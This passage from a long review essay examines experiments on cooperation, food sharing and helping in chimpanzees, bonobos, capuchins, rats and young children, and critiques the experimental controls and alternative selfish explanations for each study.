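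The children may not be typical either. Most of the evidence on children comes from Western countries. Sauciuc and Persson describe a comparison of infants from three human and three chimpanzee settings that found overlapping ranges of behaviour and no uniquely human way of sharing attention. Children's habits also differ between cultures, so a preference found in German kindergartens might reflect an upbringing that encourages children to play together.

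There is also evidence that apes sometimes help others to coordinate. Wild chimpanzees that see a threat are more likely to give an alarm call if their companions don't know about it, which looks like an attempt to inform them. This conflicts with the claim that apes communicate only for their own benefit, but it is indirect evidence about joint work, since a chimpanzee could warn its companions without enjoying working with them.

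The use of food in the tests also matters, because chimpanzees that avoid shared meals might still enjoy other kinds of joint work. Bullinger and colleagues defend using food because the theory is about how humans came to forage together. That is a good reason to test foraging, but it doesn't justify a conclusion about joint activity in general.

Sauciuc and Persson think that the abilities needed for cooperation evolved gradually and that apes and humans differ in degree. The choice tests do not settle whether they are right, because the 20-point gap between German three-year-olds and chimpanzees at one sanctuary could come from a human adaptation, from upbringing or from both. Testing children from several cultures would show how far the preference for cooperating depends on upbringing. Rekers and Bullinger both proposed testing bonobos, which might like company at a meal more than chimpanzees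 do.

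## What happens when one partner can take more than its share?

The loose-string task usually gives each animal its own food cup. Other devices require joint work but leave the animals to divide the food, so one can take most of it. De Waal and Davis (2003) point out that this makes mutualism risky. They give the example of hyenas that bring down a wildebeest together and all eat at once, but not necessarily equal amounts.

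An animal may share food in such a test for selfish reasons. If the effort of pulling offsets the value of half a piece of food, as in the earlier example, a partner that gets no more than that will stop pulling, and neither animal will eat. A selfish animal that can grab everything should therefore leave its partner slightly more than half a piece.

In 1997 Chalmeau and his colleagues reported a similar result with two orangutans, using the paired handles described earlier. The pair succeeded in the first session without training and became faster over 30 sessions, although one of them took 92% of the food. He put his hand where the food would fall before recruiting his partner, sometimes by pushing the partner towards the free handle.

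If each success had released 10 pieces, the partner would have averaged 0.8 of a piece, which would still be worth an effort equivalent to half a piece. The pair's behavior fits the idea that an animal keeps cooperating because some food is better than none. But the partner seemed to pull whenever the other was there, so habit or pushing may explain its persistence just as well. Ravens that had lost their whole share to a cheat pulled less afterwards, and chimpanzees cooperated less than bonobos when all the food was in one dish.

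### Capuchins that share with a helper

De Waal modelled a task on the way capuchins hunt, in which a group chases the prey but only one monkey catches it (Olson, 2000, *De Waal study shows monkeys share food*). In the experiment, two monkeys sat with a mesh partition between them, facing a tray that neither could pull in alone (de Waal and Berger, 2000, *Payment for labour in monkeys*). The tray held two transparent bowls, and in all four trials of a test the apple slices were in the same one. The monkey at the other bowl, the helper, could eat only what it got through the mesh.

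Helpers pulled even though their own bowl was empty, and the owner of the food shared it about 90% of the time. In a control, the researchers removed the helper's bar and made the tray light enough for the owner to pull in alone. Owners let their neighbours take more food when the two had pulled together than when the owner had pulled alone.

De Waal and Berger's title suggests that the owner was paying for help. The owner could also have been sharing to get help in the next trial. Suppose the bowl holds 10 slices and the helper will pull again only if it got two slices last time. An owner that keeps everything eats 10 slices and then gets no more help. One that gives up two slices in each of the first three trials and none in the fourth eats 34. Even an owner that gives no weight to its partner's food (*w* = 0) therefore has a good reason to share in every trial but the last.

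The owner may also have shared food it valued less, since the tenth slice is probably worth less to it than the first. That could explain why it shared at all, but not why it shared more after joint work. The partner's pressure or position is a better alternative to the idea that the owner was rewarding its partner for helping. A monkey that has just pulled a bar is already beside the tray and expects food, so it may reach through the mesh more eagerly than one that has had nothing to do.

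Another experiment, Longacre's *Do Capuchin Monkeys Display a Sensitivity to Unequal Effort Contributions in a Snowdrift Scenario?*, gives some reason to doubt that capuchins keep track of a partner's work. It used a game named after two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift, each of whom would rather the other dug but would dig rather than stay stuck. The monkeys did not adjust their behaviour to what the partner contributed, and seemed to learn only from the food they received in that session. An animal that doesn't notice how much its partner has done can hardly reward it for the work, although Longacre measured effort rather than sharing.

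### Taking turns at the better food

Brosnan, Freeman and de Waal (2006), in *Partner's Behavior, Not Reward Distribution, Determines Success in an Unequal Cooperative Task*, gave capuchins a similar tray with food in both cups. In some trials both cups held the same food, and in others one held a grape and the other apple slices, which the monkeys liked less.

The researchers had expected unequal rewards to damage cooperation, but it held up. In Emory Report, Brosnan said she was surprised that cooperation depended on how the monkeys dealt with the unequal distribution, not on the distribution itself. Pairs that tended to alternate who got the better food succeeded more than twice as often as pairs in which one monkey dominated it.

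These monkeys may have cared about fairness, but they could also have cared only about their own food. Suppose a grape is worth 3, the apple is worth 1, and the effort of pulling offsets 1.5. Monkeys that take turns average 2 each, so pulling is worthwhile for both. If one always takes the grape, the other gets less than its effort is worth and should stop pulling. Pairs that took turns were probably also more tolerant, which would have helped them succeed anyway.

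Brosnan and de Waal (2014), in *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness*, argue that animals compare their rewards with a partner's to judge whether the partnership is worth keeping, and may leave a partner that takes too much. De Waal told Emory University (2014) that neither animals nor humans necessarily care about fairness in itself, and that "they are interested in keeping good relations". On this view, an animal can divide food evenly for the selfish reason that it wants its partner to come back.

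### Freeloading in an open chimpanzee group

A monkey behind a mesh partition cannot find a new partner, and outsiders cannot steal its food. Suchak and colleagues (2016), in *How chimpanzees cooperate in a competitive world*, removed both restrictions by giving all 11 members of a chimpanzee group access to the tray with one or two barriers described earlier. The chimpanzees received no training. They had 94 one-hour sessions, half for teams of two and half for teams of three. Each time a team succeeded, a small piece of food, such as a grape, dropped down a funnel to each animal that had worked.

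The chimpanzees learned on their own that working together brought food. As more of them learned this, competition increased. Dominant animals pushed others away from the apparatus, some chimpanzees took food that others had worked for, and joint successes fell. Cooperation later recovered and rose above its earlier level.

The researchers counted each successful joint pull as one cooperative act. They counted physical aggression, displacing another animal from the apparatus, and freeloading as competition, and freeloading included failed attempts to steal. Inquirer's *Chimps prefer cooperation over competion* reports 3,656 cooperative acts and more than 600 competitive events, while Scientific American's *Like Humans, Chimps Reward Cooperation and Punish Freeloaders* reports 3,565 cooperative acts. Suchak's dissertation on the same experiment uses both counts of cooperative acts, but only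 3,565 fits its other totals of 8,233 rewards and more than 1,000 successes by teams of three.

Emory University's *Chimpanzees choose cooperation over competition* (2016) reports that the animals cooperated five times as often as they competed. That ratio is hard to interpret. The chimpanzees succeeded about 38 times an hour, and if the experimenter had baited the tray half as often, the number of cooperative acts would have roughly halved, even if the animals were just as cooperative. The chimpanzees also couldn't get these treats by working alone, so the ratio doesn't measure a preference for cooperation.

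Animals sometimes displaced others to get a preferred position rather than to get food without working. In 132 of the 282 displacements, another position was free, and in 124 of those the displacer wanted the place it usually preferred. It could then have worked for its food like the others.

Outright stealing was rare. The chimpanzees tried to steal 175 times and succeeded 91 times, so thieves got only 1.1% of all rewards. Animals stole more often when they outranked the victim and when they were sitting nearby rather than occupying a place at the apparatus. Mai, one of the oldest females, never worked and got all her rewards by freeloading.

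The table shows what happened after these 175 attempts. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one attempt could have several consequences.

| Response | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The victim left | 44% |
| Neither animal reacted | 28% |
| The thief left | 22% |
| The victim stayed but would not pull until the thief had gone | about 15% |
| The two fought or threatened each other | 9% |
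| A bystander stepped in | 8% |

A dominant animal could also lose out when a partner refused to work. In one session Katie displaced Tara, who had been working with Borie. Borie completed one more trial and left, so Katie had no partner. Katie went over to Tara and made peace with her, and the two returned to the apparatus together. Tara took Katie's favourite position, and Katie worked at the tray instead. Katie needed someone to pull with her, so her peacemaking may not mean that she was sorry.

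### Did punishment bring cooperation back?

Suchak and colleagues credit the recovery to the chimpanzees choosing their partners and punishing competitive individuals. The evidence for punishment is weak. Bystanders intervened 14 times, 12 times after a fight and twice after a protest, so they may have been reacting to the commotion and not to the theft. They took sides in ten interventions and favoured the victim in nine. If bystanders took sides at random, this would happen only about 1% of the time, but several sometimes joined the same fight, so the ten cases were not independent. Nine interventions against thieves in 175 attempts would also do little to deter theft.

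Leaving was much more common, and it could have discouraged theft by removing the thief's source of food. Victims left about as often after failed thefts as after successful ones, which suggests that they weren't simply reacting to a lost grape. But the comparison included only seven animals, and the victims may have left out of fear of a higher-ranking neighbour.

Schmidt and Tomasello (2016), in *How chimpanzees cooperate*, objected that Suchak's team had not shown that any of these responses changed the freeloaders' later behaviour. They also noted that more than half of the attempted thefts succeeded, and that a bystander might have wanted the food for itself. Competition could have declined without punishment, because working for food brought more rewards than stealing it. The average chimpanzee got about 750 rewards over the experiment and stole only eight of them.

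They also suspected that much of the freeloading was really theft between animals that were working together, because the published analysis did not separate workers from outsiders. Suchak separated them in her dissertation and found that outsiders stole more than workers did, which answers this objection but not the one about deterrence.

Their most important objection is that the apparatus had already divided the food. A chimpanzee that ate from its own funnel was respecting a division made by the experimenters, which is easier than agreeing on one. *Ape duos and trios*, an earlier report on the same group, suggests that chimpanzees and capuchins failed in previous open-group tests partly because one animal could monopolise the only source of food. Suchak's experiment shows that chimpanzees can keep working together in a crowd when each worker's food is reasonably safe. A newly formed group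 of 15 also kept working together, with a success rate that was lower but, as Schwing and colleagues note, still remarkably high.

### Children and chimpanzees with three rewards against one

Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, tested what happens when joint work leads to unequal rewards. Two children pulled a board that had two marbles at each end. As it moved, one marble rolled across, leaving a "lucky" child with three and the other with one. In the control, the board was already within reach, with the marbles divided the same way.

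Children aged two and three gave up the extra marble more often after pulling together. But they might have felt that the marble still belonged to the child who had started with it. A second experiment therefore began with all four marbles in one place and added a control in which each child pulled a separate block, to test whether any kind of work was enough. Three-year-olds shared more after joint work than in either control, while two-year-olds shared about equally in all three conditions.

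The lucky child might also have shared to keep its partner willing to pull again. To rule this out, the researchers ran a third experiment with a single trial and checked that each three-year-old knew there would not be another. The children shared equally in 9 of 12 pairs that had worked together and in 3 of 12 that had worked side by side.

This difference is more likely to come from a belief that the proceeds of joint work should be divided equally than from concern for the partner. The lucky child gives up one marble so that the other gains one, so the model used earlier predicts sharing only if *w* is above 1. Concern would explain the difference only if the children valued their partner's marble more than their own, but only after joint work.

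That idea seems to have limits at this age:

- **An absent partner.** In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, children divided nine stickers between themselves and a puppet that had left the room. They kept 5.4 on average after tidying up together and 5.7 after tidying up alone, so joint work made no reliable difference. The puppet's presence may have encouraged fairer sharing in an earlier version.
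- **A large advantage.** *Non-Egalitarian Allocations among Preschool Peers in a Face-to-Face Bargaining Task* describes an experiment in which one child had 10 pieces of food and the other had one. The richer child gave away only 1.5 pieces on average, mostly when the other child prompted it.

Hamann and colleagues gave 12 chimpanzees a similar board with four grapes. As the chimpanzees pulled, one of the unlucky partner's grapes fell onto a see-saw near the lucky animal. The researchers tried three versions, each with a control in which the chimpanzees had not worked together.

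| Who could tip the see-saw | What happened to the fallen grape |
|---|---|
| Either chimpanzee | The unlucky one took it in 63% of trials, and the lucky one never tipped it over to its partner |
| Only the lucky one, in either direction | The lucky one took it in 98% of trials |
| Only the lucky one, which could give the grape away but not get it | The lucky one gave it away in 17% of trials |

Working together made no reliable difference in any version. In the first, the lucky chimpanzee willingly let its partner take the grape in only 4% of trials. Most of the equal divisions therefore happened because the unlucky animal was quick enough to take the grape.

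Hamann told Science News, in *Kids share, chimps stash*, that the chimpanzees had thoroughly grasped how to use the see-saw, so a failure to understand it may not explain why they didn't share. In training they had often tipped food into the next room when they could go and fetch it. That is good evidence that they knew where the food would go, but it doesn't show that they thought about their partner getting it.

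### Payment or pressure?

Two other experiments also found that chimpanzees do not share more food in return for help. Melis, Schneider and Tomasello (2011), in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, share food in the same way*, varied whether a pair had worked together for the food, which did not change how they shared it. *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders* describes a stricter test with groups of three, in which the chimpanzee that got hold of the food could share it with its helper or a bystander. It kept most of the food and did not favour the helper. The best predictor of another animal's share was how close it was to the food at the moment of capture.

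Position also matters for the capuchins, because a helper that has just pulled in a tray is likely to be close to the food. De Waal and Berger did not have a helper and a bystander compete for the same food, so their result can't show whether helpers got food in return for helping or because they were close to it.

A helper could end up with a larger share by begging more, even if the owner did not care who had helped. Sauciuc and Persson note that the chimpanzees in the 2011 experiment by Melis's team begged more after joint work and received more as a result, although the difference was not statistically significant. They add that chimpanzees beg mostly from friends, so experimenters who choose the pairs may see less sharing than would happen naturally.

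Chimpanzees in the wild also share meat after a hunt, but they can do so for selfish reasons. According to *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes*, they share under pressure from others that beg and harass them, or to keep the support of allies, whereas young children share the rewards of joint work without such pressure.

Competition for partners gives a selfish animal another reason to offer more than the least its partner will accept, because it has to outbid its rivals. Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, let two chimpanzees make offers to a third, which could accept only one offer. The proposers raised their offers over successive trials.

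Without such competition, chimpanzees often keep what they can. In *Chimpanzees monopolize and children take turns in a limited resource problem*, two partners needed the same tool to get a reward. Children took turns and used the tool about equally, while in most chimpanzee pairs one animal kept it. Selfishness could explain this, but so could the weaker animal being afraid to reach for the tool.

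### Rats that can take five pellets

A prisoner's dilemma gives each player a reason to exploit a cooperative partner, even though both do badly if both try it. Charron, Talbot and Plamondon (2025), in *Exploring rodent prosociality*, describe a version for rats by Wood and colleagues. Two rats in separate compartments could each press a lever or leave it alone. The table gives the pellets each received, with rat A's first:

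| | B holds back | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A presses** | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets five pellets by pressing and one by not pressing. If B presses, A gets nothing either way. A selfish rat that considered only the current trial should therefore press. Charron and colleagues report that rats were nevertheless willing to hold back so that both got food.

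Generosity is an unlikely explanation. If A expects B to hold back, holding back is worth 1 + *w* to A and pressing is worth 5, so *w* would have to be above 4 for A to hold back. The rats may instead have learned that pressing makes the partner press too. If B copies A's last choice, A gets 5 pellets in ten trials by always pressing and 10 by always holding back.

But two rats would do better by taking turns pressing than by always holding back. Taking turns would give each rat 25 pellets in ten trials. Steady restraint is therefore weak evidence that the rats had worked out how to gain the most from their partner.

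Restraint is also hard to tell from inactivity, because the cooperative choice in this game is to do nothing. Once both rats press, neither gets any food, and both may gradually stop. This would look like a return to cooperation. A useful control would keep the same payoffs but replace the other rat with a machine that copies the rat's last choice. If rats hold back just as often with the machine, they are probably responding to the pattern of food and not to another rat.

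## Do animals help when only the partner is rewarded?

Experimenters can turn a cooperative test into a test of helping by feeding one animal early, so that if it pulls again, only its partner can get food. Tsubaki and Mizuki, the chimpanzees in the early loose-string experiments, sometimes let go of the rope after eating and left the other without her food, but other chimpanzees kept pulling.

### Pulling for a partner after eating

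Greenberg, Hamann and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzee helping in collaborative and noncollaborative contexts*, gave chimpanzees a pulling task with three conditions:

- **Help during joint work.** Two chimpanzees started pulling together. One got its reward first, and the other still needed help to get its own.
- **Help without joint work.** One chimpanzee got a reward for nothing, and the other needed its help to get one too.
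- **Unneeded help.** One chimpanzee could pull for the other, but the other could manage without it.

The chimpanzees pulled for their partner more often when it needed help than when it did not, and the partner did not have to beg. But they helped no more when working together than when not, whereas children in a similar task helped more once they had started working together.

Comparing the first two conditions tests whether working together makes a chimpanzee more willing to help its partner. A chimpanzee that stays at the rope until its partner has eaten looks loyal, but if it pulls just as readily for a partner it has not been working with, the joint work made no difference. The result matches what Hamann's team found with grapes, which chimpanzees did not share more after working together.

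The condition in which help was not needed makes it unlikely that the chimpanzees just enjoyed pulling, but it is weaker evidence against another selfish explanation. Tennie and colleagues suggest that in some helping experiments chimpanzees keep at a task whenever food is in view. Food stuck out of reach may keep a practised animal working, whoever is going to eat it. An experimenter could check this by leaving the food stuck and taking the partner away.

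Tamarins also pull for a partner, but less willingly. Katherine Cronin and Charles Snowdon tested pairs of tamarins on a box with two handles, and later changed the payoffs so that only one monkey got food. The unfed monkeys kept cooperating, but pairs succeeded less often than when both ate. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016), in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, summarise an experiment by Marc Hauser's team in which one tamarin alone decided whether to pull. The tamarins accepted unequal rewards as long as they got something, but stopped pulling when only the partner ate. They also gave more food to a monkey that the researchers had trained always to give than to one that never gave, so some of their giving may have been repayment.

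De Waal describes two capuchins, Sammy and Bias, working at the counterweighted tray discussed earlier. Sammy was in such a hurry to eat that she let go before Bias had reached her own food, and the tray slid back. Bias screamed for about half a minute. Sammy then returned to her bar and helped pull the tray in again, although her own cup was now empty. She may have felt for Bias or wanted the noise to stop. We can't tell which from a single incident, without a comparison case in which the partner stayed quiet.

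### The prosocial choice test and its controls

In the prosocial choice test, the animals do not work together; one decides and the other only receives. The usual apparatus has two shelves, one above the other or side by side, between two cages. Both shelves have food on the actor's side, but only one also has food on the partner's side. The actor pulls a bar to bring in one shelf, and the other stays out of reach. In another version, the actor chooses between tokens of different colours and trades one with the experimenter for food.

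An actor may feed its partner in most trials out of habit or because it likes the sight of more food. Researchers therefore repeat the test with the partner's cage empty. Either cause should produce the same choices in both conditions, so if the actor provides the food more often when the partner is present, that is evidence of concern for the partner.

In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm* (Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2022), bonobos chose the generous option in about 79% of trials, but they also chose it in about 84% of control trials. The first figure is therefore not evidence of generosity. The researchers think the bonobos had learned to choose this option in training, when they could collect the food from both sides themselves.

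The empty cage is an imperfect control because company alone can make an animal more active. A stricter control keeps the partner in the room but where it cannot get the food. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues knew of only two choice experiments that had used this control by 2016, one with chimpanzees and one with dogs.

When the shelves are side by side, an actor may also sit near a friend and pull whichever bar is closest. This would make it look more generous to friends than to others. Stacking the shelves avoids the problem.

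Training can also hide generosity. An animal that cannot stop itself from pulling the fuller shelf will pull it whether or not a partner is present, so the comparison will show no difference even if the animal cares about its partner. A null result is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it seems.

### What chimpanzees chose

Joan Silk and her colleagues published the first of these tests on chimpanzees in 2005, using animals from two captive colonies. No chimpanzee chose food for both more often when a partner was there to eat it. Whether the partner's food lay on the upper or lower shelf did affect their choices.

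Keith Jensen and his colleagues reported a similar result in 2006. In some trials the actor ate whatever it chose, and in others it got nothing and could only decide whether its partner would eat. The chimpanzees usually pulled the table that fed the partner, but they did so just as often when the partner couldn't get to the food. Sauciuc and Persson point out that the chimpanzees also favoured one side, which can be a sign that they didn't understand the task.

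Another experiment makes this a serious objection. After a choice test, Sarah Brosnan and her colleagues opened the way to the partner's cage, so the actor could eat the food it delivered there. One tray had food on the far side and the other had none. The chimpanzees chose the tray with food in only 58% of 16 trials. An animal that can't reliably feed itself using the far side of the tray is unlikely to feed a companion that way on purpose, so its indifference in the earlier trials is weak evidence about its motives.

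Victoria Horner and her colleagues got a positive result in 2011 with a simpler method. Each chimpanzee chose from a bucket that held many tokens of two colours. One colour earned food for both animals, and the other earned food only for the chooser. The chimpanzees chose the colour that fed both about 60% of the time, and more often with a partner than without one. Sauciuc and Persson write that the chimpanzees overwhelmingly favoured this colour, which seems too strong for 60%.

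The chimpanzees had tried each token only five times beforehand, and nobody tested whether they knew what the colours meant. The food was wrapped in paper, so they may have learned to like the rustle of unwrapping, and so to prefer the token that led to more of it. But unless the experimenter made less noise when the partner was absent, this would not explain why the chimpanzees were more generous when the partner was present.

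Reviewers disagree about how the partners' begging affected the actors' generosity in Horner's study. Sauciuc and Persson report that begging made the actors more generous and only harassment made them less so, while Marshall-Pescini and colleagues report that the actors were least generous to partners that begged. By either account, the chimpanzees did not give food to end harassment.

Bailey House and his colleagues, in *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, wanted to know why these experiments disagree. Chimpanzees might be less generous when they are getting food themselves, or the choice between two trays might be too complicated for them. In their first study, chimpanzees in Texas could come and go as they liked, and each trial offered a single handle to pull or leave alone. Whenever a pull brought food to the puller, they nearly always pulled.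 When it brought them nothing, they rarely did:

| What a pull did | Trials | Share in which the chimpanzee pulled |
|---|---|---|
| Fed only the partner | 72 | 15% |
| Fed nobody, no food in view | 78 | 5% |
| Fed nobody, one piece of food beside the partner's bin | 83 | 7% |

These percentages come to about 11, 4 and 6 pulls. The important comparison is between the first and last rows, because food was in view in both. If the chimpanzees did not care whether the partner ate, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. At most, they were slightly generous, since they left the partner unfed in 85% of the trials in which a single pull would have fed it.

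In the second study, which offered two options at once, the chimpanzees did not seem to care what the partner got, whether or not they got food themselves. House's team concluded that task complexity probably explains much of the variation between experiments.

### The mothers and their offspring

The touch-screen experiment in Japan gave much higher figures. According to *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, when the six chimpanzees could choose between feeding both animals, only themselves or only the partner, they fed both in 79% of trials, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Five of the six did so in 82% to 100% of trials. The sixth, Pan, fed only herself in 70%. None fed only the partner in more than 3% of trials.

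When the researchers later offered only two options, the chimpanzees mostly fed themselves rather than the partner alone. In trials that mixed different pairs of options, five of them did so at least 75% of the time, and the sixth, Cleo, split her choices evenly. These chimpanzees were willing to feed a relative when they lost nothing by doing so, but most would not give up their own food to do it.

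The 79% is hard to compare with Horner's 60% because the touch-screen study had no condition without a partner. Each chimpanzee was also alone for 200 training trials and could collect food from both feeders, so it may have learned to like whatever set off both. This can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee that still valued the feeders equally should not have preferred its own when it had to choose between them. The actors had noticed that the partner's feeder no longer gave them food, and five of them still usually set off both.

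The actors here may have been more generous because they wanted to avoid trouble with a partner in the same booth, which might also explain the daughters' choices.

### Bonobos and children in the choice test

Verspeek and colleagues gave a stacked version of the test to a group of 13 bonobos at a Belgian zoo. Each bonobo first had to show that it understood the shelves by choosing the one with more food in 8 of 10 consecutive trials, with both sides within its reach. The seven that passed could then take part whenever they liked, with any companion that sat down at the other end.

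The seven bonobos chose food for both in 53% of trials when a companion could reach the food and in 49% when a clear panel blocked it. No individual chose it reliably more often when the companion could reach the food. Five of the seven had a favourite handle, which may have hidden a weak preference for feeding others. The check before the test makes confusion less likely than in Brosnan's experiment, but it showed only that the bonobos could use the shelves to feed themselves.

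Children also do poorly in this test. Sauciuc and Persson describe a study of children aged three to eight who chose the generous board in 59% of trials with another child present and 50% without. The five- and six-year-olds showed no preference. In another experiment, two-year-olds were generous only if the adult receiving the food said she wanted it. Few people would conclude that five-year-olds do not care about other children, so failing the test is weak evidence that chimpanzees or bonobos are indifferent to each other.

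| Animals | Generous choices, partner able to eat | Generous choices, nobody able to eat |
|---|---|---|
| Bonobos, earlier experiment | About 79% | About 84% |
| Bonobos tested by Verspeek and colleagues | 53% | 49% |
| Children aged three to eight | 59% | 50% |
| Chimpanzees with the touch screen | 79% (three options) | Not tested |

### Feeding the group, and sharing the care of young

Judith Burkart and her colleagues developed a simpler test, the group service test, and in 2014 published results for 15 primate species, including humans. A whole group has access to one sliding tray. Pulling its handle brings a piece of food within reach of other group members, but not of the animal pulling. A counterweight drags the tray back as soon as the animal lets go, so it has to keep hold while another eats. The animal pulling has to keep track of only one piece of food and decide only whether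 to pull.

Species differed greatly, and the best predictor of helping was how much animals other than the mother help look after the young. In marmosets, for example, fathers and older siblings share the work. Burkart's team argue that shared care favours animals that look for chances to feed others without waiting for a request. Chimpanzees, whose mothers raise their young largely alone, delivered food in about 12% of trials in the last two sessions.

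Verspeek and colleagues ran the same test on bonobos, for which two hypotheses made opposite predictions. If shared care produces generosity, bonobos should do badly because they share little care. If selection against aggression produces it, they should do well because they are supposedly peaceful.

The bonobos pulled in 29% of 350 trials but delivered food in only eight, about 2%. All eight deliveries came from the three youngest animals that pulled, aged five to seven. The adults took hold of the handle several times but always let go before anyone could take the grape.

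This fits the shared-care hypothesis, although only one group was tested. The young apes may not have meant to help when they delivered grapes. They are less able to restrain themselves than adults, and the sight of a grape may have made them pull and hold on. The researchers couldn't run the control in which the group sees the grape but nobody can take it, which might have settled the question. They also note that earlier experiments in which bonobos helped or shared food mostly used young animals, so age may partly explain the disagreement about the species.

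The adults' behaviour is also ambiguous. They may have been checking how the tray worked and then lost interest, or they may have let go because they saw a companion was about to eat, which would be closer to spite than indifference.

Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe pointed out that Burkart's team always ran the control sessions, in which the food was blocked, after the main test. The animals may have pulled less in the control because they were bored, not because they saw that their help was useless. Mixing the two kinds of session would have avoided this problem.

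The pattern has exceptions. Researchers have found no generosity in some experiments with animals that share care, including cottontop tamarins, meerkats and carrion crows, but have found it in some animals that don't share care, including long-tailed macaques, capuchins and a cichlid fish. The methods varied, so a single failure to find generosity is weak evidence, but the positive results show that shared care is not necessary for every kind of helping.

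Shared care of young is common in only a few branches of the primate family tree, which also makes its link to generosity hard to test. Marmosets and tamarins are close relatives and may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, so several species that score highly may amount to only one or two independent cases. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues recommend testing the link outside the primates, where shared care has evolved many times.

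The hypothesis is most plausible as an explanation of unprompted feeding. It explains less about animals that help when a companion shows a need, as chimpanzees often do.

### Tests of giving assistance

In an assistance test, the animal sees a companion trying to do something and can help it succeed. Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025) note in *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* that these tests generally give more positive results than tests in which the animal chooses whether a partner receives a benefit.

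In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) reported three experiments. In the first, mentioned earlier, an unfamiliar person reached in vain for a stick, and chimpanzees handed it over as often without a reward as with one. In the second, chimpanzees still helped when they had to climb into a raceway to fetch the stick. In the third, one chimpanzee tried to open a door held shut by a chain, and an unrelated chimpanzee could release the chain to let it reach food.

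Tennie and colleagues object that the chimpanzees in the first two experiments had handed things to their keepers before and had sometimes been given food for it. Animals that have been given food only occasionally for an action tend to keep doing it long after the food stops. This would explain why the reward made no difference. In a similar experiment, capuchins handed things over only for food.

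Habit explains the door test less well, since the chimpanzees had to use a newly learned skill for another animal, but the companion's struggles may have drawn them to the chain. Melis, Warneken and colleagues examined this in *Chimpanzees help conspecifics obtain food and non-food items* (2010), using a device that released food or tokens into the partner's room. In the three conditions that Marshall-Pescini and colleagues compare, the actors helped most when the partner could rattle the chain noisily. When the partner couldn't rattle it, the actors released the reward about as often whether or not the partner could collect it.

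The missing control is a partner that rattles the chain from a place where it cannot get the reward. If the actor released it just as often, the noise alone would explain the help.

Passing a tool is harder to explain this way. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) put two chimpanzees in adjoining booths. One needed a stick for its task and the other needed a straw, but each had the tool the other needed. Scientific American's *Chimpanzees Help, But Only When Asked* reports that when chimpanzees could see the partner's task, they tended to pick the right tool, and that 90% of their offers followed a request. With their view blocked, they still usually offered something when asked.

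These chimpanzees had no reason to expect food for handing over a tool, so training is an unlikely explanation. They also knew something about what the partner needed. But they gave mostly on request, so they may have given to stop the begging.

### The same action, with the opposite effect

Tennie and colleagues tested chimpanzees from a group that had done well in earlier assistance tests. Six actors could release a wooden peg to unlock a food box that a companion in another room was shaking. For the other seven, releasing the peg locked the box.

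At first the two groups released the peg in 83% and 86% of trials. Both rates then fell over the 16 trials, with a brief rise at the start of each session. Animals behave this way when an action stops being interesting and earns them no food. If the researchers had tested only the first group, they could have reported that chimpanzees help each other at a high rate.

The actors had not yet used the box themselves and probably did not understand it, so the researchers let them operate the peg and then walk through to collect the food. When they could eat the food, the group that needed to release the peg did so in 96% of trials, and the group that needed to leave it alone never touched it.

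The researchers then put a companion back at the box. Both groups released the peg even less often than before. The group that could have helped released the peg no more often than the group that could only do harm, and no more often than when the companion sat in a room without a box. Afterwards, every actor again operated the peg correctly for its own food.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain this second result, since the actors knew what the peg did to the box. They may not have realised that the companion would benefit as they had, but this seems unlikely, since they watched the companion shake the box for food. With only six actors in one group and five in the other, the experiment could have missed a weak tendency to help. It is still good evidence that the same chimpanzees' earlier help came partly from curiosity and habit.

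Rat experiments raise a similar problem. In a 2011 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, free rats learned to open a tube in which a companion was trapped. When a second tube full of chocolate chips was placed beside it, they opened both and shared the chocolate. When Alan Silberberg's team then had the trapped rat escape into a separate area, free rats took much longer to open the door, which suggests that they had mainly wanted company. They also kept trying to open a door that never opened, so some of their efforts did not depend on the result.

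### Why do the two kinds of test disagree?

Chimpanzees sometimes help a partner get food. This is evidence against the suggestion that, as a general rule, food makes them competitive and they help only when none is at stake. Melis's chimpanzees were as willing to release food as they were to release tokens, and Greenberg's chimpanzees pulled in food for a partner that had not asked for it.

Complexity explains more, because a choice between two trays holding three pieces of food in total is harder to follow than a single decision to act or not. House's results and the children's poor scores fit this explanation. The partner's behaviour probably matters too. In many assistance tests the partner visibly struggles or asks for help, while in many choice tests it sits behind two barriers some metres away.

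But it is also easier for an animal to pass a simple test without trying to help. An animal that presses, pulls or pushes anything in front of it will seem helpful if every action helps. A choice between two options guards against this, because the animal has to pick the one that helps. The higher scores in assistance tests are therefore partly due to weaker controls.

Brocard and colleagues considered another possibility, that chimpanzees recognise kind acts as people do but respond to them differently. They showed 16 students and four zoo chimpanzees silent videos of two people or animals interacting. The scenes ranged from grooming to hitting, and 30 other people rated how much each one benefited the receiver. After each video, the viewer touched one of the two figures on the last frame. Chimpanzees got food whichever figure they touched.

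Chimpanzees and students were both more likely to touch the figure that had acted when the act was kinder. The chance rose by about 2.7 percentage points with each step up the six-point scale, or 13.5 percentage points across the whole scale. The chimpanzees chose the acting figure an estimated 3.6 percentage points less often than the students, with a plausible range from 16 points less often to 11 points more often. Four chimpanzees are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the species.

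The result makes it less likely that chimpanzees in choice tests fail to notice whether an action is good for someone. It doesn't show that they value kindness. They may have been avoiding the aggressors, and even a selfish chimpanzee can prefer a kind companion because it is safer to be near.

### Repayment or regard for the partner?

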